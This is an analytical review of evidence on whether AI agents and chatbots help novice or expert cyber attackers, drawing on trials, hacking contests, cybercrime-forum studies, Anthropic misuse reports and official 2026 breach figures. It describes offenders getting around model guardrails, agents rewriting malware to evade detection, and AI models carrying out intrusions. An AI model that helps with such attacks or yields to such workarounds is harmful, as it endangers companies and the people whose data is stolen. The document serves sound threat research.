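Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the chatbots gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. A beginner who doesn't know which program to open or what an error message means might give up without help, but can get an immediate answer from a chatbot.

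Fewer novices may also have attempted the later questions, if people had to solve the early ones first, which would make any benefit there harder to detect. But if the effect is real, it matters more for getting novices started than the completion rates suggest. The volunteers had agreed to spend up to eight hours on the challenges. Someone trying this alone at home can stop after ten minutes, so help with the first step could decide whether they continue. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers as well as to fix known weaknesses.

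Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those, or about one in five of all participants with AI, needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient. The trial therefore tested chatbots with their safeguards on, and the same models without refusals might have produced more uplift.

### The same challenges, given to an agent

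Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a retest that made the trial's main result look out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Anthropic's agent, Claude Code. Running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

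The retest changed two things at once by using newer models and having an agent do the work. A study of a live hacking contest helps explain why using an agent matters. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour "capture the flag" contest at a university, where players look for weaknesses in practice systems and prove they have succeeded by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag. The researchers gave 41 participants an AI assistant, recorded 2,299 chat messages, and also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges.

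The human users often limited the results. Participants with more expertise gave the assistant more technical detail, while novices wrote poor prompts and sometimes repeated a request in the hope of a better answer. The best agent wrote its own prompts and used tools directly. It scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, at a cost of about $96. With weaker underlying models, however, all the agent designs did about equally badly, so access to tools does not make up for a poor model.

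Experience with AI also partly made up for a lack of security knowledge. Some participants who knew little about hacking contests but had used AI on many security problems achieved competitive scores. People with intermediate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. The study can't measure uplift because the groups were small, with only three participants classed as security experts, and nobody was randomly assigned to work without AI. But the results suggest that whether someone counts as a novice may come to depend as much on their skill with AI as on their hacking skill.

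In RAND's retest, researchers operated the agent, and they knew that every challenge had a solution. They did not test how many novices could install the software, keep it running and recognise when it had gone wrong, or how much more experts could do with it. In at least one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money.

Still, when prompts without security knowledge are enough to solve every challenge, an operator's security knowledge can't matter much there. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could solve the challenges, and point out that a chatbot can help with the installation. That inference seems reasonable, but the retest doesn't show how many people would try, or whether they would succeed against a company that was defending itself.

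### Practice networks and defended ones

A practice system usually doesn't respond while the attacker tries one thing after another. In a real company, security staff may notice the failed attempts and disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password. Even a small chance of detection adds up over a long attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps, only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would reach the end. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include active defenders, who may also be using AI.

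The figure of 32 steps comes from a simulated company network in the AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. With the same limit on computing, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Giving an agent ten times as much computing improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Money can therefore replace some skill, which helps both rich beginners and established gangs with profits to spend.

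Agents have since advanced much further. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. The two OpenAI models named in the title broke into it in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

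This test addresses one objection to RAND's retest, that agents might only be good at finding weaknesses planted for them. But there was still no security team watching. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A member of the public using the same model would face refusals as well as a real company's defences.

### A competition with and without agents

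Hack The Box, a company that trains security staff, ran the largest comparison of people with and without AI agents, a three-day contest in November 2025. The 120 teams with human-supervised agents and 958 human-only teams each attempted at least one of 36 challenges. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that AI raised output by up to 4.1 times among elite teams and 1.4 times overall, which would mean that experts gained far more.

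But Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* gives those figures as measures of speed. The share of challenges that teams solved shows the opposite pattern:

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
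| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

AI's advantage in challenges solved was largest when weaker teams were included, but its advantage in speed was largest among the strongest teams. An attacker who could not break in at all cares mostly about the solve rate, while one who already could may care more about speed. People still led on the hardest work, since the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

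The speed figures for weaker teams are doubtful. Mitchell reports that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar human-only teams because they often got stuck in unproductive loops. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says that AI teams overall were slightly slower, whereas Hack The Box's report says they were 43% faster. The accounts agree that the strongest AI teams were much faster than their human-only rivals.

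The solve-rate figures also depend on how results are combined across challenges. Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate on each challenge, then averaged the ratios. For example, AI teams might solve one challenge 20% of the time and a harder one 5% of the time, while human-only teams solve them 10% and 0.5% of the time. The ratios would be 2 and 10, which average 6, even though the AI teams' overall solve rate would be only about 2.4 times as high. In the real contest, among teams that completed at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

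A bigger problem is that teams chose whether to bring an agent. Those that did may have been better prepared, or may have included people who build agents for a living. Hack The Box made this problem worse by ranking teams on their results in the contest itself, so a weak team with an excellent agent could count as elite. In the call centre, by contrast, the economists knew how good workers were before they got the assistant. The elite group may also be tiny, since 5% of 120 teams is six.

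Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells training for security staff and for AI agents, and its report advises companies to invest in both. That is a reason to be more suspicious of the claim that AI is most valuable in expert hands than of the raw scores, but not to dismiss the contest results.

The company's later contest has the same self-selection problem. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* found that 17 of the top 25 teams in 2026 had agents, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents caused the stronger results. Pogorelec (2026) observes in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the teams that least needed help were the ones that brought agents. Agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points.

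In capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contests, AI agents have made the challenges too easy to tell good teams apart. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a San Francisco contest where only one team came close to solving every challenge in 2025. In 2026, 16 teams solved every challenge, and the top ten had fully automated the work.

### Why both groups can gain

A test that counts only successes on a fixed task can measure only limited gains for experts who already succeed often. An agent that solves RAND's challenges for everyone raises a novice's chance of success from almost zero to near certainty, while an expert who would have succeeded 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. The agent closes the gap between them on those challenges, but the test can't detect anything else the expert gained.

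The expert has gained time, though. If a job that used to take eight hours now takes one, the expert can attack more targets or try something harder. Real intrusions offer many ways to use that time because the attacker isn't given a set target or goal. The attacker has to decide which company is worth attacking, what to do when defenders respond, and how to make money from the access. A novice with an agent may do these things badly. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an intruder whose agents got into 14 companies, but who left serious gaps in his own work.

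The expert's advantage may not last, however. In the Zero Energy test, agents found a way into an unfamiliar network on their own, which used to be one of the more open-ended parts of an attacker's job. As agents take over more of these decisions, differences between attackers may depend less on technical skill and more on money, criminal contacts and willingness to take risks.

There still seems to be no published trial that gives novices and experts the same agent and has both attack a defended network. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses why such trials are difficult, including how quickly models change. For example, RAND finished testing people in January 2026, and by April an agent could solve every challenge it had set them. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice who used an agent on hacking challenges. It found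 that the agent made cybersecurity easier to get into, much as RAND's chatbots seem to have done, but it had no randomised comparison.

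## What members of cybercrime forums say about AI

Trials measure what volunteers can do when researchers give them AI and a target, so they don't show how offenders use AI on their own. Some offenders discuss this on cybercrime forums, where they trade tools, ask for help and show off. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied these discussions from the launch of ChatGPT onwards in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* They found that AI coding tools mostly helped people who could already program and did little for beginners.

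The researchers used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They included a whole thread if even one post matched, so some threads had little to do with AI.

The researchers read 3,203 of the threads closely. They drew 600 at random, half spread across topics, and used a language model to pick the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI coding. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant. Hughes and colleagues warn that the model's picks, taken alone, would make AI coding look much more common on the forums than it is. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions to get to know the communities better.

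They later extended the search to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. The language model had picked 548 of the 575, so the findings for 2026 come from a smaller sample that leans heavily towards AI coding.

### Why beginners gained little

People who could already program used AI much as they had used search engines and reference sheets, to understand error messages and write routine code. Many success stories came from legitimate jobs or hobbies. Members often said that users had to know what to ask for and be able to notice when the answer was wrong. Daniotti et al. gave a similar explanation for why only senior developers produced more code with AI.

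Beginners had less to gain from AI because cybercrime had already become easy for them. Early hackers often built their own tools. Later hackers sold their tools to people who couldn't have built them, and eventually rented them out as services with customer support. Today, a beginner can buy a ready-made script for many kinds of attack, or get it free once it has become less effective. A chatbot that writes a mediocre program therefore doesn't help someone who can already copy a good one.

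AI seems to favour novices less on the forums than in RAND's trial, where novices appeared to gain more from chatbots than technical participants did. This may be because RAND's volunteers had to work through each challenge themselves, with or without AI, while a beginner on a forum can use an attack that somebody else has built.

Some sellers advertised chatbots made for crime, such as WormGPT. Members asked for free access to these and speculated about what they might do, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners using them successfully. People claiming to have developed one of these products eventually said anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick.

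Beginners also come to the forums for company. Learning to hack has long meant joining a group, picking up its slang and earning the respect of people with more skill, and a chatbot offers none of that. Several members complained about AI-written posts because they had come to talk to people. However, people who are happy to learn alone from a chatbot have little reason to join a forum, so forum members may be unusually keen on company.

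Other observers of the forums mostly agree that skill matters. Check Point Research, part of a security company, found in early 2026 that successful users combined good AI methods with expertise in their field. But *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), a study of 163 forum threads from the first seven months of 2025, quotes a member with some experience who called AI a huge time saver and was frightened by what a beginner might do with it.

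### Bulk content and falling returns

AI spread fastest among people who were already producing low-quality material in bulk. Some forum members fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from advertising. From 2024 they complained that this income was falling because many people were asking chatbots instead of searching and Google had started showing AI summaries above its results. They responded by using AI to produce more pages.

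Suppose someone earns $10 a month from each of 100 such sites, or $1,000 in total. If income per site falls to $4, they need 250 sites to earn the same. AI may make the extra 150 sites cheap enough to be worth building. But competitors can do the same, which pushes income per site down again, and everyone needs even more sites. The economic model predicts this crowding. Hughes and colleagues think it may make some of these schemes unprofitable, or leave room for only a few people.

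Members described using AI to mass-produce e-books, which might bring in a few hundred dollars a week, and to promote dubious cryptocurrencies. They also used it to make networks of fake social media accounts behave less mechanically, so that they would be harder for platforms to detect. Most of these methods still needed a lot of human work. People edited the text, added automated posts gradually to avoid bans, and replaced accounts when a platform closed them.

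AI therefore raised output per person in these schemes, but many people may have ended up working on a larger scale for about the same money. Other internet users still receive the extra spam. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes a similar pattern in October 2026, when criminals were mainly sharing tools, prompts and access to AI to expand existing kinds of fraud.

### AI coding in 2026

In January 2026, forum members began using Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as legitimate programmers did. Hughes and colleagues chose their 2026 sample in a way that would have made AI coding look common anyway, but a separate keyword count showed a rapid rise in threads mentioning Claude.

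Most of this coding was ordinary software work for illegal businesses rather than writing attacks. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful out of the tools. Other members had working programs that were becoming hard to maintain. Members discussed agents mostly for dull administrative tasks and running fake accounts.

People also repeatedly announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Many reported falling prices for software work and a shortage of freelance jobs. Hughes and colleagues conclude that everyone had come to be expected to use AI for coding, and that it no longer gave anyone much of an advantage.

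The unsold projects suggest that writing software was not what held their makers back. Better coding tools barely change the expected payoff for someone who can build a program in a weekend but can't find customers or victims. A person with an established criminal business already has a use for the new code.

### What guardrails cost offenders

Guardrails are the measures, including refusals, that developers use to stop their models from helping with harmful requests. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, forum members found it fairly easy to get around them. By late 2024, they were complaining that methods that worked were hard to find and usually lasted no more than a week.

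Many then turned to open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer's supervision. A downloaded model doesn't change, so a trick that works on it keeps working. But members found these models slower and much less capable than the leading commercial ones, and running them took a lot of computing power.

Hughes and colleagues argue that guardrails reduce harm by making misuse harder, even when people can get around them. A business that relies on a workaround that may soon stop working is hard to automate or expand. Paid services for making sexual deepfakes, covered in a later section, also suggest that many customers could not easily make the images themselves.

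The extra work probably discourages beginners most. If finding a way around a model's refusals took five hours a week, a gang with ten full-time members would hardly notice, but someone trying fraud on two free evenings a week might give up. Skilled programmers often avoid the problem because a request for ordinary code contains nothing that would trigger a refusal.

The forums can't show how much guardrails hinder offenders, since nobody can observe the same offenders without guardrails. If beginners would get little from an unrestricted model anyway, guardrails are only part of the reason they fail. The best evidence that guardrails do hinder offenders is that forum members kept spending time and money on avoiding them.

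Better open-weight models could weaken that effect. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports counts by the security company Bitsight from 16 forums between February and August 2026. Discussion of getting around guardrails grew by roughly three quarters, so members still seemed to think commercial models were worth the effort. But mentions of open-weight models such as DeepSeek also rose sharply, and Bitsight saw skilled offenders moving towards them.

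### Layoffs as a route into crime

Forum discussions about AI and jobs increased sharply from mid-2025. Many forum members have legal jobs in computing, and the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that many feared losing them. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's most important effect on cybercrime may come through lost jobs, because mass layoffs and a poor job market could push skilled developers into fraud and hacking.

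In the economic model, a layoff lowers a person's legal earnings. A programmer who earns $5,000 a month legally and could make $3,000 from crime, after allowing for costs and the risk of punishment, has no financial reason to offend. If they lose the job and their best legal alternative pays $2,000, they have one. If AI caused the layoff, it would have caused a skilled person to enter crime without making them any better at it.

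There is little direct evidence yet that AI is pushing programmers into cybercrime. The posts show that people are worried, not that they have changed careers, and programmers who already spend time on cybercrime forums are not typical of the profession. Criminal work may not be secure either. *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, describes offenders who fear that AI will reduce paid work in writing malicious software. A good programmer may also be a novice at finding victims or laundering money.

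### How much to infer from silence

Hughes and colleagues base their conclusions partly on what forum members did not post. For instance, they found no credible accounts of AI discovering new security flaws and almost no discussion of agents running the logistics of hacking businesses.

An offender with a profitable method has good reasons to keep quiet about it, since posting would help competitors and the police. The study also used only forums open to anyone, so it leaves out invitation-only groups. Its data end in July 2026, before the increase in attacks that the next section covers.

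Hughes and colleagues accept that some people may be using AI successfully without saying so, but argue that if AI were changing hacking, a market in tools, adaptations or services would normally have appeared. Earlier innovations in cybercrime led to guides and products for sale. AI was also so fashionable that anyone who could demonstrate a reliable method would have gained status and customers. Members did talk a great deal about using AI to produce content in bulk, where it worked.

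This is a reasonable argument, but people can also stop discussing a method because it works. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues think may be because the methods had matured and no longer needed discussion. The lack of talk about hacking is different because it did not follow an early burst of shared successes. Even so, the amount of talk is an unreliable guide to how much people use a method.

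Sources also disagree somewhat about whether a market for illicit AI tools has appeared. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes one that matured in 2025 and made crime easier for less skilled people. However, its evidence for this comes mainly from advertisements, which show only what sellers promise. The security company Rapid7 found subscription services by early 2026, but most seemed to repackage existing models.

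A busy market is weak evidence that the products work, because some of the customers may be getting cheated. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) reports that sellers pass off ordinary AI models as hacking software and charge beginners $20 to $50 for a subscription. Herley and Florêncio suspected much the same of the phishing tools sold to beginners.

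Dupont and colleagues studied 163 threads, including some from forums that vet their members, which partly answers the objection about closed groups. They concluded that criminals were still experimenting with AI and that many of the specialised tools were poor or fraudulent. But vetted members may also hold back their best methods, and some posters were probably undercover security analysts. The study's data also end a year before those of Hughes and colleagues.

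More recent evidence suggests that useful tools may be appearing out of public view. According to Pogorelec, a seller on a restricted forum was offering an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen AI accounts. The seller claimed that it had produced 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but Bitsight could not verify this. Hughes and colleagues expected to see products much like this one if AI were changing hacking, but their data leave out this kind of forum. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes criminals who had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and Google believes they developed the exploit with AI.

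Offenders might not even need a market. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* found that in the first half of 2026, they increasingly ran AI tools on their own machines and had less need to search underground networks for specialised services.

The study is also better evidence that novices were gaining little than that experts were, because beginners ask for help in public and like to show off, while experts have more to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that widespread success would have a 70% chance of being visible on open forums among novices, but only a 20% chance among experts. If we started with even odds that each group was succeeding and then saw no sign of either, the probability of success would fall to about 23% for novices but only to about 44% for experts.

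Agents may also weaken the evidence on novices, because a beginner whose agent does the whole job has much less reason to post on a forum than one who has a chatbot's broken code to complain about.

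## Hackers caught using Claude, and the rise in attacks in late 2026

A company that runs an AI model can read the instructions users type into it, including those from offenders who keep quiet on forums. Anthropic looks for people who use its Claude models for hacking, bans them and publishes some of what it finds. Unlike forum posts, these findings show what people actually did with AI. But they cover only the users Anthropic catches, and it rarely knows what those users could do before they had AI.

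### What Anthropic measured in 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out other banned accounts they had too little detail about. For each account, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, to list the techniques Claude had helped with, and counted 13,873 actions in all.

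Most of these people wanted help preparing attacks. About two-thirds (560 accounts) used Claude to write malicious software. Only 54 used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same analysis, reports that the least skilled users used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this small gap as a sign that AI now does highly technical work for people who could not do it themselves.

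Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, made up of three parts:

| Part of the score | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | The user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection, plus other intelligence about them |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How much the model could help with the harm, with more points for agents and other automated access |
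| Impact | 0 to 30 | What the activity caused or could have caused |

Claude itself graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and tools. It considered how much expertise the work required, how well the user carried it out, and whether they used custom or common tools.

Risk formulas often multiply such parts together, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, because they wanted a high score for someone who had built a dangerous program but not yet used it on anyone. The score therefore measures how much an account should worry defenders and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

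The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this rise, but they also saw more users with low or middling skill asking for help during live attacks. Skill, as Claude graded it, correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28), so it would account for only about 8% of the variation there.

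### Whether skill still separates attackers

A count of techniques includes failed attempts, so someone who tries 16 techniques and fails has the same count as someone who uses 16 to empty a company's database. A state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more techniques than the campaign's 30. A small gap in the count is therefore poor evidence that skilled and unskilled attackers have become alike.

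The skill grades are also doubtful. Claude graded people partly on the difficulty of the work and the quality of their tools, but Claude may have done that work and built those tools. It could have mistaken a novice with a good agent for an expert, or graded an expert as a novice because their instructions were short and lazy. Such mistakes would make the measured link between skill and risk weaker than the real one.

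The choice of accounts could also have produced the small gap between 16 and 20. For example, 1,000 novices might include 900 who try 4 techniques and give up and 100 who persist and try 16, while 100 experts each use 20. The average novice would then use about 5 techniques, roughly a quarter of the expert's number. But if investigators have enough detail only on people who used more than ten, their data will exclude the 900 novices who gave up, and the remaining novices will average 16 techniques, compared with 20 for the experts.

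Experts may be missing from the data too, if they asked only for ordinary-looking code or ran an open-weight model on their own computers. We don't know whether any missing experts used more techniques than the hackers in the data or hid them better.

The US telecoms company Verizon used 11 months of the same data in its yearly report on data breaches. According to theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, Verizon found that most of the malicious software people wrote with AI used well-known techniques that already had many public examples. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved rarer techniques with few earlier examples. This fits what Hughes and colleagues found on the forums, where beginners could already copy most of what a chatbot might write for them. It also suggests that up to early 2026, AI rarely helped the people Anthropic caught go beyond well-known techniques.

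More people with little skill were using Claude inside networks they had broken into, which is probably the most useful finding about novices. The stages of an attack that follow a break-in used to require knowledge that few beginners had. But the analysis doesn't show how often these people succeeded, or how well they would have done with the hacking tools already for sale.

### Four operations, from most to least skilled

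Individual cases reveal more about what hackers could do before they used AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several hacking operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical, so they show what is possible but not how common it is.

The most skilled group was probably a team of Russian state spies. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known hacking group, partly because of its methods and targets. The group went after more than 20 organisations, mainly government, diplomatic and defence bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It already had the targets and custom tools one would expect of professional spies.

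AI made this group faster and harder to stop. Defenders normally slow spies down by learning to recognise their malicious software, which forces the spies to write new software. This group's agents checked whether security products recognised its software and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer did. If that works reliably, attackers can get around each new defence with very little effort. People still chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions when necessary.

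The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it, are harder to classify as unskilled or expert. One of them broke into a software provider, and they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected stolen login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says the people running such attacks often did not understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to AI.

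That is good evidence that AI can replace technical knowledge. One operator also exposed their own server and several of their account credentials, which looks like a beginner's mistake. But these people already knew which data was valuable and how to make money from it. The same operator ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records. Another attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. As the economic model predicts, having these ways to make money makes AI more useful to them than to a newcomer who can't sell stolen data.

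The third operation involved a Chinese-speaking group, probably in the city of Changsha. Anthropic's account mentions several operators and identifies two of them as undergraduates, who already had training that a novice lacks. They were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing with another for a job in offensive hacking. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes the group's members as two undergraduates, which leaves out the other operators and makes the group sound like beginners.

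These two might have counted as technical participants rather than novices in RAND's trial. AI seems to have let their group attempt work that usually requires specialists. The group's AI agents searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock, and one search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. It targeted about 50 organisations and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

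Of the four cases, this is the clearest sign of AI raising the ceiling on what attackers can do. Anthropic also says that none of the operations relied on an entirely new technique, but this is compatible with the finding because attackers can use an old technique to exploit a newly discovered flaw.

In the fourth operation, a single French-speaking "hacktivist" (someone who hacks for a political cause) went after 42 targets in the spring of 2026, including political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. They took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing campaigns. They also built a site where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

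Anthropic presents this as AI turning low-level activists into serious threats, but it says little about what the hacktivist could do before using AI. The hacktivist had a custom scanning tool, used a previously undocumented flaw to get into at least four websites, and had several AI models check one another's findings. An experienced programmer might well work this way, but so might a beginner who kept asking Claude what to do next, and we can't tell from the published account which this was.

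The hacktivist also had an easier job than a thief in one respect, because someone who wants to expose political opponents can publish the stolen data without finding a buyer or a safe bank account. If AI does turn novices into serious hackers, we might therefore see it first among people who aren't trying to make money.

### A better candidate for an unskilled offender

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes someone closer to a true novice, who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that this person depended on AI for the core parts of the program, such as the encryption, and could not have built or fixed them alone.

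If that is right, AI brought someone into a trade that used to require a capable programmer. But the judgement is based on a stranger's conversations with a chatbot, and people sometimes ask for help with things they could do more slowly on their own. The sales also don't show that the product was any good.

Someone who sells ransomware also avoids much of the work of using it, such as breaking into a company, negotiating with the victim and collecting a ransom. This novice may have succeeded partly by choosing the one job in the business where writing the program was the main difficulty. The buyers still needed those other skills, though a cheaper supply of ransomware could help them too.

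### Fewer people or less skill

Anthropic concludes from its 2026 cases that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. It argues mainly that a lone hacktivist, scattered criminals and a state spy each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

This argument conflates two effects AI can have, reducing the number of people an attack needs and reducing the skill each of them needs. Suppose an attack takes ten person-months of skilled work, and AI can do nine of them. One skilled person can then finish in a month what used to take a team of ten. A novice might manage the remaining month of work if it consists of choosing targets and reading summaries, but probably not if it requires noticing that the agent has misunderstood the network.

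The Russian and Changsha cases mainly show the first change, because people with skill or training did more than their numbers would normally allow. The ShinyHunters cases show some of the second change. The hacktivist could fit either, and only the ransomware seller looks like someone who started with very little skill.

The security writer Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that skill and ability used to amount to the same thing, but computers have separated them and AI is widening the gap. A person with a good agent may be able to break into a network without having the skill to do it. RAND's retest is strong evidence for this on practice systems, because an agent solved every challenge from prompts that contained no real security knowledge.

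Together with that retest, Anthropic's cases make its conclusion believable as a claim about what AI can do. They are much weaker evidence that unskilled people are now carrying out many sophisticated attacks. To judge that, we would need to know how many novices tried and failed, and a collection of the most striking cases leaves them out. Anthropic also has mixed motives, since reports of powerful misuse make its models look capable but the company look careless.

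The cases fit the economic model well. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the possible reward about the same, so marginal targets become worthwhile. This applies to established gangs as much as to newcomers, though the gangs may notice it first.

In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic describes, however, a person directed every step, so cheaper and more automated attacks are not necessarily worse.

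### Official figures from late 2026

After Anthropic's cases and the forum study ended, governments began to report more attacks. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), addressed attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that let an AI agent plan and carry out an intrusion. Security testers use them legitimately, but criminals and spies have also adopted them.

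*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of AI programs that carry them out, cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial models. Compared with human attackers, the programs work faster, search more thoroughly and learn from their failures immediately.

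The NCSC found nothing new about the weaknesses attackers were exploiting, and it thinks ordinary good security would prevent nearly all of what it has seen. It did not publish a count. Only three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of software flaws companies were finding and fixing (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The evidence may have changed quickly, or the two statements may describe different things, since an attacker can use AI without exploiting any of the newly found flaws.

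Japan has actual numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal data, and Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission has published monthly counts of those caused by unauthorised access:

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October (first 16 days) | 830 | 51.9 |

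The daily rate was therefore about five times as high in October as in September. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) notes that the 2,094 reports since April already exceeded the 1,256 for the whole previous financial year.

But these are counts of reports, and the Commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same incident. One attack on a shared service can also affect many companies. In November, an attack on the Japanese data service KARTE led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that one attack would produce more than twice as many reports as there were in the first half of October.

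Jiji Press describes a private survey that found only 237 breaches in November, 52 of them at providers of cloud services to businesses. Until the summer, such providers had suffered fewer than ten a month. The survey and the Commission evidently count different things, so the lower total doesn't mean that attacks fell after October. Both show a steep rise in the autumn, and attacks on shared providers may explain much of it.

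The Commission's table doesn't record whether attackers used AI. Nippon.com says many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. This is plausible given the timing and the British reports, but the number is unknown.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) warns that AI-enabled campaigns have targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. "Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The FBI gives no count of incidents. The US cybersecurity agency CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents involving agentic attack programs, but The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) notes that CISA doesn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. CISA agrees with the NCSC that attackers are using familiar methods more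 quickly and against more organisations at once.

### Newcomers or existing groups

We can't tell who carried out attacks from the total number alone. The formula for total harm separates the number of offenders from the number of attempts each makes, but official figures show at most the product of the two. A fivefold rise could mean five times as many offenders, or the same offenders attacking five times as often. In Japan, it could also mean that a few attackers had found targets with more customers.

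Detection may have changed too. The NCSC says today's attack programs are noisy, which makes them easy to notice. Defenders looking for a well-publicised tool will also recognise it more often than they would have a few months earlier.

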